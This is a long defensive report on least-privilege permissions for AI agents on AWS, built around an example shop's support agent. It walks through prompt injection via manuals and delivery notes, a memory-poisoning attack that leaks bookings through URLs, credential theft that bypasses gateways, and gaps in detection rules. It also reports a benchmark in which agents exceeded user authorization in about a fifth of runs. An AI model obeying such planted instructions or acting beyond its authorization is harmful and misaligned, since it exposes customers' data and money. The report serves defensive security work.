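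This attack depends on someone in the second account attaching the attacker's layer. Liu and colleagues write that this could happen by accident but do not measure how often it does. Still, the attack shows a gap in the protection that separate accounts provide. If the shop's accounting agent loads code from the support agent's account, an attacker who can change that code may get into the accounting agent even without permission to invoke it.

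The paper argues that removing unnecessary permissions cannot fundamentally solve the problem, because attackers can also chain permissions that functions need. Its twelve confirmed cases only partly support this. In all of them, the dangerous permission was granted on a wildcard, and naming specific resources would have shortened or broken many of the chains. The paper itself recommends naming resources, adding conditions and keeping powerful roles separate.

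The argument is stronger for functions designed to change other functions. One confirmed AWS application has a function that attaches layers to existing functions. The customer could limit it to a few named functions, but anyone who took it over could still run code in those.

About 8% of the tested AWS applications had a suspected chain. The rate among all serverless applications may be lower, because the researchers chose ones with custom policies. They also had no complete list of real chains to compare with, so they could not measure how many the tool missed. They did not test AI agents specifically, though an agent that runs on these services uses the same permissions.

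In a comparison of seven existing IAM tools, three could detect individual risky permissions, but none could follow chains across functions and accounts. The researchers' own tool checked 200 applications in under two and a half minutes, fast enough to run whenever a team installs an application.

The support agent's narrow role has none of the permissions behind the twelve confirmed cases. It cannot assume or pass roles, or change functions. It can reach another identity only by calling the refund function, so a reviewer would also have to read that function's code and role to know what a thief could make it do.

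## How can a team find the smallest role an agent needs?

The support agent's narrow role is short because the shop has only three tools and each does one job. A larger application can have dozens of functions, some written by developers who have left, and the team may not know which permissions each function uses. The team can find out from records of past calls or from the code. Newer systems try to choose permissions separately for each task.

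### How often developers grant too much

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) compares the permissions developers wrote with the ones their code uses. It covers 789 AWS applications with 1,293 Lambda functions, all from public GitHub projects with at least ten stars. The projects all use the Serverless Framework, a deployment tool whose settings file can list an application's permissions alongside its functions.

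The researchers' program, PrivLess, searches each function's code and its dependencies for requests to AWS services. It then looks up the permissions each request needs in a database the researchers compiled from AWS's documentation, software libraries and ready-made policies. Any permission the settings file grants beyond these is excess.

The permissions a function needs can be hard to look up. Downloading a file from S3 normally requires `s3:GetObject`, but requesting a particular version requires `s3:GetObjectVersion` instead. Other permissions, such as those for automatic logging, don't correspond to any request the function itself makes. PrivLess therefore counts some of the unexplained permissions a developer granted as necessary if the function already uses the same service in a similar way, which makes its estimate of excess permissions more cautious.

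The paper found excess permissions in 376 applications, or 47.7%. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The gap between the averages is much wider, at 683 granted and 2.4 needed, because a single wildcard can stand for hundreds of actions. But the paper's introduction gives different averages, so the median is a safer guide. The paper also reports that 76.7% of applications needed four permissions or fewer and that 65.3% had five or more. At least 42% must therefore have had more than they needed, which supports the main result.

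Some of the excess permissions could help an attacker with privilege escalation, which means gaining more access than an identity should have. The paper reports that 18.8% of applications had unneeded permissions of this kind, but it lists only 93 of 789, which is 11.8%, and 19 that needed them. The category is also broad. The researchers sorted permissions by keywords, and their rules would count an AWS action that only returns the caller's identity.

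In one case study, all 11 functions in a restaurant-ordering application could use every action in CodeDeploy, AWS's service for releasing new software versions. A release pipeline needs those actions, but the functions never call them. The CodeDeploy actions made up 517 of the application's 570 permissions, counting each function's permissions separately. In another case study, all 18 functions in a photo application could use seven face-recognition actions that no code called, perhaps because the developers had planned a feature and dropped it.

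Most developers (88.6% of the sample) also wrote one policy for the whole application. One starter project has five functions that create, list, fetch, update and delete records. Each function needs permission for one database action but has permission for six, so an attacker who took over the function that lists records could delete them.

The 47.7% figure covers only actions, not resources. An application that reads one bucket but has permission to read every bucket would pass if reading was the only action in its policy. Wildcards appeared in the resource settings of 79.8% of applications, and 354 applications had one that matched every resource. Other wildcards were narrower, and some may have been reasonable, like the asterisk that lets the support agent download any file from the manuals bucket. Even so, the share of applications that broke least privilege in some way was probably well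 above half.

*ALPS* (Shin, Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a much higher estimate from the security company Check Point, that 98% of serverless functions have too many permissions. Such estimates depend heavily on the sample and on what counts as excess.

None of this measures agents directly, because Yeboah-Duako and Datta did not select applications that use language models or report on them separately. They also had to leave out most of the AWS projects in the languages they could analyze, because those projects defined no permissions of their own. Public projects include many demonstrations and starter kits, whose developers may take less care than a company with customers.

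The cause probably carries over to agents, though. For both applications and agents, developers write the list of permissions separately from the code. A missing permission causes a failure that someone fixes, but an unnecessary one doesn't stop anything from working. The wildcards in AWS's own starter toolkit suggest that agent developers take the same shortcuts.

### Deriving a role from logs

AWS advises developers to start an agent's role with no permissions and add only what each task requires. It recommends identifying those permissions with IAM Access Analyzer, which drafts a policy from the CloudTrail record of an identity's past requests. The shop could run the support agent under a broader role for a few weeks, preferably in a test account with invented orders, and then generate a draft policy.

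This method needs no access to the source code. It also works when a model chooses the calls, because AWS records a request the same way whether a programmer or a model chose it. The shop should check that its logs cover individual file downloads and table lookups, since a draft can't include calls that are missing from the logs.

The obvious weakness of this method is that it can miss rare calls. If none of the shop's test customers asked for a refund, a role based on those weeks would have no permission to call the refund function, and the first real customer to ask for one would get an error. Running the test for longer helps, but some events, such as a product recall, may happen only once in several years. Shin and colleagues object to log-based tools partly because the tools take so long to collect data.

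A developer who sees the error will probably add the missing permission. That is right for refunds, but AWS lists it as a common mistake to add permissions after access errors without checking whether the access was legitimate. This check matters more for agents than for ordinary functions. If the support agent suddenly fails to read a supplier contract, an instruction hidden in a delivery note may have caused the attempt, in which case the role should block it.

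A role drafted from logs can also be too broad, because the agent may have made unnecessary calls, such as listing every bucket before opening a manual. If someone tricked the agent during the test, the draft would also permit the attacker's calls. A person therefore has to review the draft and ask why the agent needs each permission.

AWS suggests temporary access for rare but powerful actions. AWS customers can use a Lambda function to build an approval process that grants the permission when someone needs it and removes it afterward. The shop could grant permission for bulk refunds this way during a recall and keep it out of the everyday role.

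The role also needs regular review, because developers change tools and forget to remove old permissions. AWS recommends checking for these every three months. In its guide to the stages of agent security, AWS notes that "drift is common" once teams have written their first least-privilege policies.

### Deriving a role from code

Code analysis can find the refund call even if nobody has ever asked for a refund. Shin and colleagues' ALPS system works out a policy from a serverless function's source code in five steps.

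1. It identifies the programming language and the cloud provider from the file type and the libraries that the code imports.
2. It uses CodeQL, a code-analysis program, to break the code into a tree of its parts. A line that saves a file to S3 becomes separate entries for the service, the operation and the file's details.
3. It searches the tree for requests to cloud services, including requests inside helper functions, and traces where their values come from. A bucket's name might come from an environment variable, for example.
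4. It matches each operation to an IAM action and a resource. It follows every branch of the code, so a refund that happens once a year counts as much as a daily order lookup.
5. It writes the policy in the format that AWS, Google Cloud or Azure uses.

The user can choose how detailed the policy is. The broadest version names only the actions, the next adds the main resource, such as a bucket, and the narrowest also specifies the individual items and variables in each request.

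ALPS then adds a second layer of protection inside the function. A language model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for this task, rewrites the function so that it checks each cloud request against a list of allowed calls. If an administrator later gives the role too many permissions, the function still blocks requests that are not on the list.

The researchers tested the analysis on 8,322 functions from real projects. The paper reports that ALPS extracted a policy at the most detailed level for 7,891 of them (94.8%), but its table lists 331 failures, which would leave 7,991 successes (96%). Neither figure measures how many policies were correct, because a success means only that ALPS produced a detailed policy. The researchers did not report running all those functions to see whether they still worked.

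In one demonstrated attack, a function with a wildcard permission to call other functions used it to write false data to a database it could not access directly. ALPS found that the function needed access only to its own database, and the same attack then failed. The extra checks added an average of 3.9 milliseconds to each run on AWS, 5.5 on Google Cloud and 7.2 on Azure.

The evidence for the rewritten code is weaker. The researchers measured how closely the model's output resembled reference code, and the training raised one common similarity score from 24.2 to 77.5 out of 100. A high score is weak evidence that the code is safe, because a security check can look almost identical to the right answer and still let through a request it should block.

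An attacker may also be able to avoid the checks. Someone who can run code inside a Lambda function can take the role's keys and send requests without using the function's own code. Only the IAM policy helps against that attacker. The checks are more useful against an attacker who can misuse the function's normal features but cannot run code.

### When the model chooses the call

Code analysis has trouble with values that don't exist until the program runs. ALPS failed mainly on functions that got a resource's name from a user or from another service's reply, and on functions whose requests require a wildcard. Yeboah-Duako and Datta had a related problem with the photo application, because their program could not follow how a programming framework passed AWS connections around.

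An agent can have many such values, because the model fills in the details of each tool request. How much this matters depends on the tools. The support agent's orders tool always looks up one row in one table, and the model supplies only the order number. The shop can find the action and the table by analyzing that code, and it needs nothing else to define the role.

If the shop had instead written a general database tool that let the model supply the table and the operation, the code would contain no list of tables, so the analysis could only allow all of them or produce no result. A shell tool or code interpreter is even harder to analyze, because the model has not yet written the code that makes the requests. Developers who want a small role should therefore give the agent narrow tools.

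Logs and code make different mistakes, and a comparison of the two drafts can expose many of them.

| Situation in the shop | Role based on logs | Role based on code |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked for a refund during the test | Wrongly leaves out the refund call | Includes it |
| The code still contains an old discount feature that nobody uses | Leaves it out | Wrongly includes it |
| The model chooses the table when the agent runs | Includes only the tables it chose during the test | Cannot tell which tables to allow |
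| An attacker misled the agent during the test | May include the attacker's calls | Unaffected, unless a general tool allows them |

If a call appears in the code but not in the logs, the shop can trigger it on purpose in its test account or delete the code that makes it. A call that appears only in the logs is more suspicious, since a general tool or an intruder may have made it.

### Permissions that change with each task

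Even a perfectly derived role covers everything the support agent ever does, so an agent telling a customer how to descale a kettle could also pay refunds. If the agent had permission only to read manuals during that conversation, an instruction hidden in a manual could not produce a refund.

The obstacle used to be the work involved. A company can't have an administrator change an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's tasks arrive as text, however, and a program can read them and choose permissions in a fraction of a second. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a design that does this in three layers:

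- A fixed limit for each department sets the most that its agents may ever do.
- A classifier, which is a small language model trained for one job, reads the task description and predicts the permissions the task needs.
- A set of rules removes dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests.

The agent gets a permission only if all three layers allow it. The classifier and the program that issues credentials run outside the agent, so a compromised agent cannot change their decisions after the task begins.

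Noyan used 600 invented office tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task's label listed the smallest set of permissions it required, out of 15. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Four of the permissions were high-risk and counted three points each, eight counted two, and three counted one, so an agent with all 15 scored 31. The main result is the share of those 31 points that each setup removed.

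| Setup | Risk points removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions for every task | 0% | 0% |
| Department limit only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier only | 84.2% | 21% |
| Department limit and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three layers | 84.4% | 23% |

The classifier therefore removed most of what a department-wide role leaves exposed. It could not have removed much more without refusing more permissions that the tasks needed. Noyan's figures imply that a perfect classifier, which keeps every needed permission, would have removed at most about 85%.

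The problem is in the last column, where 23 of the 100 tasks under the combined system would have failed or stopped to ask someone for more access. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for real use, which required that fewer than 10% of tasks lose a needed permission and that average precision be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that a task needed. None of the settings met both conditions. The score also rises when any permission is removed, including a necessary one, so a higher score can come with more failures.

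Noyan compared the classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model from Anthropic, after showing it six examples. With the same thresholds, Haiku removed a needed permission from 11% of tasks but gave unnecessary ones to 42%, compared with 23% for the trained classifier. A simple method based on word counts did much worse than either and removed needed permissions from 43% of tasks.

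Noyan thinks a better model might not fix this, because some of the 15 permissions are too coarse. A single permission to read the database covers both harmless and sensitive records, and it accounted for about a third of the remaining risk from unnecessary permissions. In one variation, a fixed list of approved uses replaced the classifier's decisions about external email. This cut the share of tasks that lost a needed permission from 21% to 18%, still well above the standard.

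The third layer made no difference in the main test because the classifier never granted a forbidden combination. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules cut between 11.5% and 13.6% of the risk points in three departments but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the forbidden pair. The rules removed one before the task began because the department was allowed both. Noyan suggests waiting until an agent has used the first permission and then blocking the second, but did not test this.

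Every task in the experiment was legitimate, so the results don't show how the system would perform under attack. An attacker who can write the task description can influence the classifier, and in customer support the customer writes it. A customer who falsely reports a broken kettle would get an agent with refund permission, just as an honest customer would. The design would protect better against instructions hidden in manuals and delivery notes, if the classifier never reads them.

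Conversations can also change topic. The customer with the descaling question may ask for a refund five minutes later, and the shop would then have to classify the conversation again without letting the manual's text influence the decision.

On AWS, a team could turn the classifier's choice into a session policy, as long as it did so outside the agent's microVM and gave the execution role almost no permissions.

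### Separate identities for agents

If several agents share a role, the logs mix all their calls and are of limited use for finding the smallest role each agent needs. In December 2026, AWS previewed a feature that gives agents separate identities, which should prevent this. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the feature as a part of IAM that also covers other kinds of software.

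The feature uses SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs. An administrator writes a template that describes a program, and AWS compares the template with the environment where the program is running. If they match, AWS's Security Token Service issues a short-lived credential for that program alone, so the agent never has to store a permanent password to prove its identity. The preview works with AgentCore's runtime and gateway and with Amazon EKS, a service for running containers.

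The credential is either a JSON Web Token, which is a signed piece of text, or an X.509 certificate, the kind that websites use to prove their identity. The token lasts an hour at most, while the certificate lasts 12 hours by default and administrators can shorten that to as little as one hour. The service that checks the credentials can set its own limit of between 15 minutes and 12 hours. Large organizations can manage the identities of agents in many accounts from one place.

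AgentCore already had workload identities. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* describes a workload identity as staying the same whether an agent uses an IAM role, an access token for an outside service or an API key, which lets a company recognize the agent across these systems. But agents still call AWS services under an execution role, so two agents with separate workload identities could share one set of AWS permissions.

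If every agent uses its own new identity instead of sharing one, the shop can take away the accounting agent's access without interrupting customer support. An administrator still has to decide what each agent is allowed to do.

Short credential lifetimes help mainly when an attacker finds a credential in an old log or backup. They do little against a fast attack. Mitigant's test of the starter toolkit's role, for example, took less than a minute, so even a 15-minute credential would have lasted long enough.

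### Rules on each tool call

Neither a role nor an identity can express a rule such as "refund no more than $1,000," but AWS already had a feature for this in AgentCore's gateway. Amazon uses that limit as an example of a rule that a customer can write in ordinary language and the gateway can check in milliseconds. For the support agent, the gateway would add a second limit on refunds, outside the refund function's own code.

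On December 1, 2026, AWS previewed a more ambitious service called Greenlight. Many companies now make a person approve an agent's important decisions, which is slow, and AWS wants to replace some of those approvals with mathematical proof (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*).

According to CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a team using Greenlight explains its rules in ordinary language, and a language model drafts formal versions. The model can also draw on the company's manuals, security standards and records of the agent's past actions. Before the rules take effect, a second program uses logic to examine the draft, checking every order in which the agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, adds that the second program looks for gaps and conflicts between rules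 and for risky combinations of access.

Once the team approves the rules, a gateway checks every tool call against them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that the gateway blocks calls that break the rules. The agent cannot see or edit the rules, or use any tool or network address the team has not approved. If a delivery note leads the model to request a forbidden refund, the gateway refuses the request.

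Rules can depend on what has already happened in a task. The shop could let the support agent load manufacturers' web pages until it has read a customer's order, and then block web requests so that the order can't leak. Noyan proposed a similar approach but did not test it. The shop's rule should interfere with fewer legitimate tasks than removing web access from the start, but the agent still couldn't load a product page for a customer who had asked about an order first.

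AWS already uses the same logical method in IAM Access Analyzer. Keeping rules outside the agent is not new either. Frank Dickson, an analyst at Dickson Research, told CBINEWS that in April Microsoft released an open-source toolkit for this. He thinks Greenlight's real advance is that it checks the rules themselves before they reach the agent.

A proof covers more than a test because it applies to every sequence of calls, including ones that nobody thought to try. But it holds only under certain assumptions, which Dickson says AWS's documentation lists clearly. Greenlight's proofs depend on tools returning correct results, so they don't catch an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". Greenlight has no information about who is a manager unless a rule or a tool call supplies it, and a rule written for one spelling of a value misses other spellings. Some checks also end without an answer.

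A proof also can't show that a team has chosen the right rules. Even with Greenlight enforcing the $1,000 limit perfectly, an attacker could request many $900 refunds, so the shop would need another rule for the total. Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst at Infotech, points out that finance staff can set a refund limit, but a person still has to interpret an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers. Departments also have to agree on the rules first, and in many companies some exceptions are unwritten and known only to long-serving employees.

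Bellamkonda adds that the protection depends on every relevant action passing through the checkpoint. If the support agent's IAM execution role can read the orders table, an attacker's code in the microVM can bypass the gateway. The shop should therefore let the agent's role call the gateway but not access the table, and put the table permissions on the gateway's own role.

That moves the problem of finding the smallest role to the gateway. AWS says each gateway has a single execution role, which must cover all the tools behind it, so the shop should not put the accounting agent's tools behind the same gateway as the support agent's. Greenlight's permission check might miss a mistake here because it examines only the runtime and gateway that the customer names. AWS warns in its documentation that the check doesn't confirm that the agent has no access to others.

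## What can a compromised agent still do inside a narrow role?

Even a narrow role must give the support agent some permissions, and an attacker who controls the agent can use them. Here, the attacker can look up any order by number, call the refund function, read and add to the agent's memory, and run one language model at the shop's expense.

IAM also covers only requests to AWS. The tool that loads manufacturers' product pages contacts the open internet, so no statement in the role applies to those requests. A parcel-tracking tool, if the shop added one, would need a delivery company's API key. An IAM policy can control who fetches the key from storage, but the delivery company decides what the key allows. If it also allows redirecting parcels, an attacker who controls the agent can redirect them.

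### The confused deputy in the order lookup

A customer asks the support agent about someone else's order. The model requests a lookup, the agent's code signs the request with the role's credentials, and DynamoDB returns the other person's name, address and purchases. AWS correctly allows this because the role has permission to read every order. It can't check whether the customer is allowed to see this one, because the request contains nothing about the customer.

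This is the confused deputy problem, which is much older than language models. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) describes the classic case of a compiler that could write usage statistics to a protected directory, which also held a billing file. A user told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it, even though the user had no permission to change that file.

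The paper defines the problem with two sets of privileges. A privilege (o, r) is a right r over an object o, such as reading a particular order. A confused deputy occurs when a user U sends a request to a deputy D, and D uses a privilege as a consequence, where

(o, r) ∉ Priv(U) and (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)

In other words, the deputy has the privilege and the user does not.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways agents differ from the compiler. A model's decisions depend on its prompt and can vary from one run to the next. Authority passes through a chain of people, programs and services. The attacker's request can arrive inside a document or an email. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarize invoices, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only.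 The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify which program called it, but it can't detect that an email prompted the call.

The usual remedy is for the agent to act with the permissions of the person it serves. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent should refuse because the employee isn't allowed to read the personnel database, even though the agent has access to it.

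### Checking the customer's identity at the table

The shop could put this check in the orders tool, which would compare the order's owner with the logged-in customer. That stops an attacker who only steers the model, as long as the tool takes the customer's identity from the login and not from the model. An attacker who runs code in the microVM can skip the tool, so a stronger check has to happen outside the agent.

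AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows how to do this for a company whose sales and finance staff share one agent. Adapted to the shop's customers, it works as follows:

1. The customer logs in, and the login service issues signed tokens that contain the customer's identifier.
2. The website sends two tokens with the chat message. AgentCore verifies one before any of the agent's code runs and passes the other to the agent.
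3. The agent sends its token to AWS's Security Token Service, which checks the signature, the expiry time, the issuer and the application that the token was meant for. The service then returns credentials that last 15 minutes and carry the customer's identifier as a tag.
4. The agent looks up the order with these credentials, and IAM compares the tag with the key of the requested row.

The comparison is a condition in the policy of the role that the agent assumes in the third step:

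```json
"Condition": {
  "ForAllValues:StringEquals": {
    "dynamodb:LeadingKeys": ["${aws:PrincipalTag/customer_id}"]
  }
}
```

`LeadingKeys` is the first part of a row's key, so the shop would have to reorganize its table to put the customer's identifier there. The shop would also remove the table from the agent's execution role. Stolen execution-role credentials would then give no access to orders, and an attacker who controlled one conversation could read only that customer's orders. The agent's code can't change the tag, because the tag comes from a signed token.

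This follows AWS's general advice to put broad limits on the execution role, limits for a single operation on the temporary session, and limits that depend on the user in a token that the resource checks.

The method fails when someone chats without logging in, because the shop has no token to identify them. The shop should let anonymous visitors ask about manuals but not orders.

AgentCore lets a caller state a user's identifier in a request header, and the agent can use that identifier to obtain the user's tokens for outside services. AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth* warns that AgentCore doesn't verify this value. If the shop's website copied it from the customer's browser, one customer could impersonate another. AWS recommends signed tokens for production. AWS customers who need the header should take its value from the user's login and let only trusted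 programs send it. Those who don't need it should deny the permission that allows it, `bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntimeForUser`.

IAM can't check which documents an agent requests from some AWS services, such as Bedrock knowledge bases, where the agent's own code adds the filter that selects a department's documents. AWS suggests a separate knowledge base for each department if a company needs stricter isolation, but creating one for each of thousands of customers isn't feasible.

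Tokens can also leak. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) treats token theft as a separate threat from the confused deputy, because the thief uses the token directly and doesn't have to trick anyone. An attacker running code in the microVM could copy a customer's token and keep exchanging it for table credentials until the token expired.

The hardest case is an instruction hidden in a manual. It takes effect during an honest customer's conversation, when the token is genuine and the customer is allowed to read the order. IAM would allow the lookup, but the attacker would still need a way to get the answer out. The token doesn't prevent the damage, but it limits it to one customer at a time.

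### False refunds

The role's permission to call the refund function has a similar gap, because it covers every refund. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between giving an agent a tool and authorizing a particular use of it. The paper examined the public code of two popular agent frameworks, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the account or amount the model supplies is acceptable. A Stripe key can restrict an agent to certain kinds of operation, but it doesn't authorize each transaction.

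Mellafe Zuvic built a checkpoint called ScopeGate that sits between the model and the tools. It blocks unlisted tools, unapproved values such as an unknown bank account, and amounts above a ceiling. It also requires a one-time key for sensitive actions, so repeating a request can't trigger a second payment. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain's normal process changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's, while ScopeGate blocked the same request. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorized requests from a model that learned from each refusal. An earlier version had let through an amount that was not a number.

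A list of approved accounts works better for a merchant with one payout account than for a shop that refunds thousands of people. The support agent's refund function should instead verify the customer's token itself, confirm that the order belongs to that customer, reject a second refund for the same item, cap the amount at the price paid and return the money to the original card. An attacker who took over a conversation could then refund no more than that customer had spent, and the money would go to the customer.

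These checks can't establish whether the kettle was really cracked. A customer can still lie to the agent, just as they could to shop staff, although an agent may be easier to fool. In the paper's tests on 27 models, cheaper ones attempted the attacker's action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the most capable. A shop that picks a cheap model therefore depends more on the function's checks.

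### Keys for outside services

A shared key for an outside service usually gives the agent the same access whichever user it is serving. AgentCore can avoid this with services that support on-behalf-of token exchange. AgentCore exchanges the user's token for a new one that works only with the outside service. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026), the new token identifies both the user and the agent. In AWS's example, the customer database Salesforce applies its own sharing rules and returns only the records the user may see.

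A delivery company is unlikely to have accounts for the shop's customers, so this wouldn't work for parcel tracking. The shop should ask for a key that can only read tracking data. AWS can also issue signed tokens for use with outside services. If the delivery company accepts them, the agent can exchange its AWS credentials for a short-lived token instead of storing a permanent key. A stolen token would expire sooner than a stolen key, but the delivery company still decides what the token allows.

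### Poisoned memory

To test how an attacker could use an agent's memory against its user, Unit 42 built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, Amazon's older agent service. The assistant could book, look up and cancel trips, and read websites, and it kept a separate memory for each user. The researchers kept Amazon's standard prompts and left its Guardrails filter off.

The attacker had no access to the system and only had to persuade a user to give the assistant a link. The linked page contained invisible instructions for the model that later summarizes the conversation for long-term memory. The assistant answered the user normally, but the summarizing model saved the attacker's instructions along with the user's travel plans.

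When the user returned days later to book another trip, Bedrock inserted the saved summary into the assistant's system instructions. The assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker by including them in the URL of a web page it requested. It used only the web tool its developers had given it.

Replacing the agent's credentials would not have ended this attack, because each new session loads the stored memory text under fresh, valid credentials. Developers can set Bedrock Agents to keep memories for up to 365 days, far longer than any temporary credential lasts.

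The attack reached only one user because each user had a separate memory. The support agent's narrow role doesn't guarantee that separation, because it allows writes to any conversation in the agent's memory store. An attacker who stole the role's credentials could plant instructions in many customers' conversations, much as Zenity planted them in other agents' memories.

Amazon told Unit 42 that Bedrock's prompt-attack filter and input checks make such attacks easy to mitigate. Unit 42 agrees that they can stop this attack and does not call it a flaw in Bedrock. But Unit 42 did not report a test with the filter on, and filters can miss reworded instructions. The shop can reduce the risk further by saving only a few fixed facts, such as the products a customer owns, instead of a free-form summary, because those facts leave little room for an instruction.

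### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can also misuse its permissions when nobody has attacked it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often this happens. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user had asked and turned them into 286 tasks in simulated settings such as email, shopping and software development.

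Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it and which actions go beyond it. In one task, the user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and lets it consult a forum. Posting the user's code there would go beyond the instruction.

The researchers ran every task with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs across 24 combinations. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high (19.1%).

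Harmless complications led agents to exceed their authority more often than attacks did. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure on the agent, the rate was 23.5% with a harmless complication, such as a vague instruction, and 17.6% with a malicious one. Agents that asked the user a question before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This doesn't prove that asking helps, since a simulated user answered the questions and always refused improper proposals.

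The researchers built every task around a known kind of failure, so the 19.2% figure is not an estimate for everyday use. But they counted only the improper actions listed for each task, so they may have missed others. A language model judged the runs and agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100.

The study can't show how many of these actions IAM would have stopped, because the simulation deliberately left them technically possible. A narrow role would have stopped some of them. For example, an agent whose only job is to recommend emails for deletion doesn't need permission to delete them. But IAM would not have blocked a forum post, since the forum is outside AWS. It also would not have stopped an agent in another run from searching outside its workspace and reading a private finance file on the same machine.

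A role also can't block an action the agent needs for other tasks, so the support agent could still issue a refund nobody asked for. Zhang and colleagues count unauthorized refunds among the financial harms in their benchmark.

### Controls outside the role

| Remaining harm | Further control | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading other customers' orders | A customer token that IAM checks at the table | Read the orders of the customer in the conversation |
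| False refunds | Checks in the refund function, and human approval for large amounts | Make small false claims that look genuine |
| Sending data out through the web tool | A firewall that allows only the manufacturers' websites | Put the data in a chat reply |
| Running up costs | Limits per customer, and a cutoff for the whole agent | Trigger the cutoff and interrupt the service |
| Misusing an outside service's key | A token for each user, or a read-only key | Do whatever that token or key allows |
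| Poisoning memory | Filtering, fixed fields and short retention | Plant instructions that the filter misses |

An attacker who runs code inside the microVM can bypass a list of permitted websites in the web tool's code by sending requests directly, but a firewall outside the microVM can still block those requests. Neither control can block the chat, which has to stay open. If the attacker is the person chatting, the agent can include the stolen data in its replies, so the shop has to stop the agent from reading that data.

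Human approval works best for a few important actions. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending everything to a person leads to "rubber-stamp approvals". It recommends sorting actions into three tiers and reserving human review for irreversible or high-stakes decisions. The shop might pay refunds under $50 automatically and hold larger ones for an employee. The employee should see the customer's messages and the order, because a misled model could summarize them inaccurately. AWS also recommends a time limit on reviews so that the agent doesn't wait forever. If no one responds in time, the safe default is not to issue the refund.

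The refund function should enforce the approval, so an attacker can't avoid it by skipping the agent's code. A rule on a gateway, such as one from AWS's Greenlight service, could add a second check.

Spending limits have to come from outside IAM because IAM evaluates each request separately and doesn't cap how many times a role can call the model. AWS's *Appendix A*, a list of recommended practices for agents, rates the risk of going without automatic cost cutoffs as high. The shop can limit messages per customer on its website, but a thief with the role's credentials can bypass that limit by calling the model directly. Only a cutoff for the whole agent would stop that spending, and it would also stop service to honest customers.

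### What AgentCore records

The shop can't investigate an attack that left no record. By default, CloudTrail records the creation of AgentCore resources but not most of their use, which AWS classes as data events that customers have to turn on and pay for. BeyondTrust lists the logging gaps for commands, code interpreters and browsers.

| Activity | Record by default | What extra logging adds |
|---|---|---|
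| Creating an agent, code interpreter or browser | A CloudTrail entry | Nothing needed |
| Running a command in an agent's microVM | The command's text, in the agent's own log | Data events add the caller's identity and network address |
| Running code in a code interpreter | None | Data events identify the caller, and application logs add the code and its output |
| Controlling a browser | None in CloudTrail | Data events identify the caller, but not what happened in the browser |
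| Calling a tool through a gateway | None in CloudTrail | Data events show the call, without its contents |
| Using agent memory | Performance metrics | Logs and traces |

The gateway entries are of limited use for checking refunds because AWS removes the contents of requests and responses, according to its *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events*. The refund function should therefore keep its own record of each order number, customer and amount. AWS's *AgentCore generate memory observability data* says that customers have to enable the logs and traces for memory.

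BeyondTrust recommends an alert on any command that contacts the metadata service, since an attacker might use such a command to collect credentials. It also recommends an organization-wide policy that blocks everyone outside a short approved list from running commands in agents.

### Alerts on unusual calls

Elastic's detection rule raises an alert when an AgentCore role calls an AWS service for the first time. It searches recent CloudTrail entries every five minutes. The rule covers roles with AgentCore's usual names and ignores services that most agents need, such as Bedrock, logging and the container registry.

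After an alert, an investigator checks whether the call came from an unfamiliar network and whether developers have just added a new tool, the most likely cause of a false alarm. If the call was unauthorized, the advice is to revoke the role's sessions, replace any secrets it could read and review everything the role did since the first strange call.

The list of ignored services leaves a large gap because it includes the ones Zenity's researchers used for most of AgentCorruption. The rule would probably have caught them only when they checked whose keys they had and when they read from Secrets Manager.

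The rule also counts only successful calls. If a thief tried the support agent's credentials on the secrets store, AWS would refuse the request and the rule would not trigger. The shop should add an alert for refused requests. A narrow role makes this alert much more informative, because the agent's tools make the same few kinds of request all day and AWS should refuse almost none of them.

Neither alert would catch a thief who only looked up orders. To detect that, the shop could count lookups and investigate any conversation in which the agent reads more than, say, twenty orders. It would first have to turn on CloudTrail's data events for the orders table.

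### Tracing an action to an agent

CloudTrail records each call under the role that made it, so requests made with stolen credentials appear under the support agent's role. Even if each agent has its own role, the log entry doesn't identify the conversation or customer behind the call.

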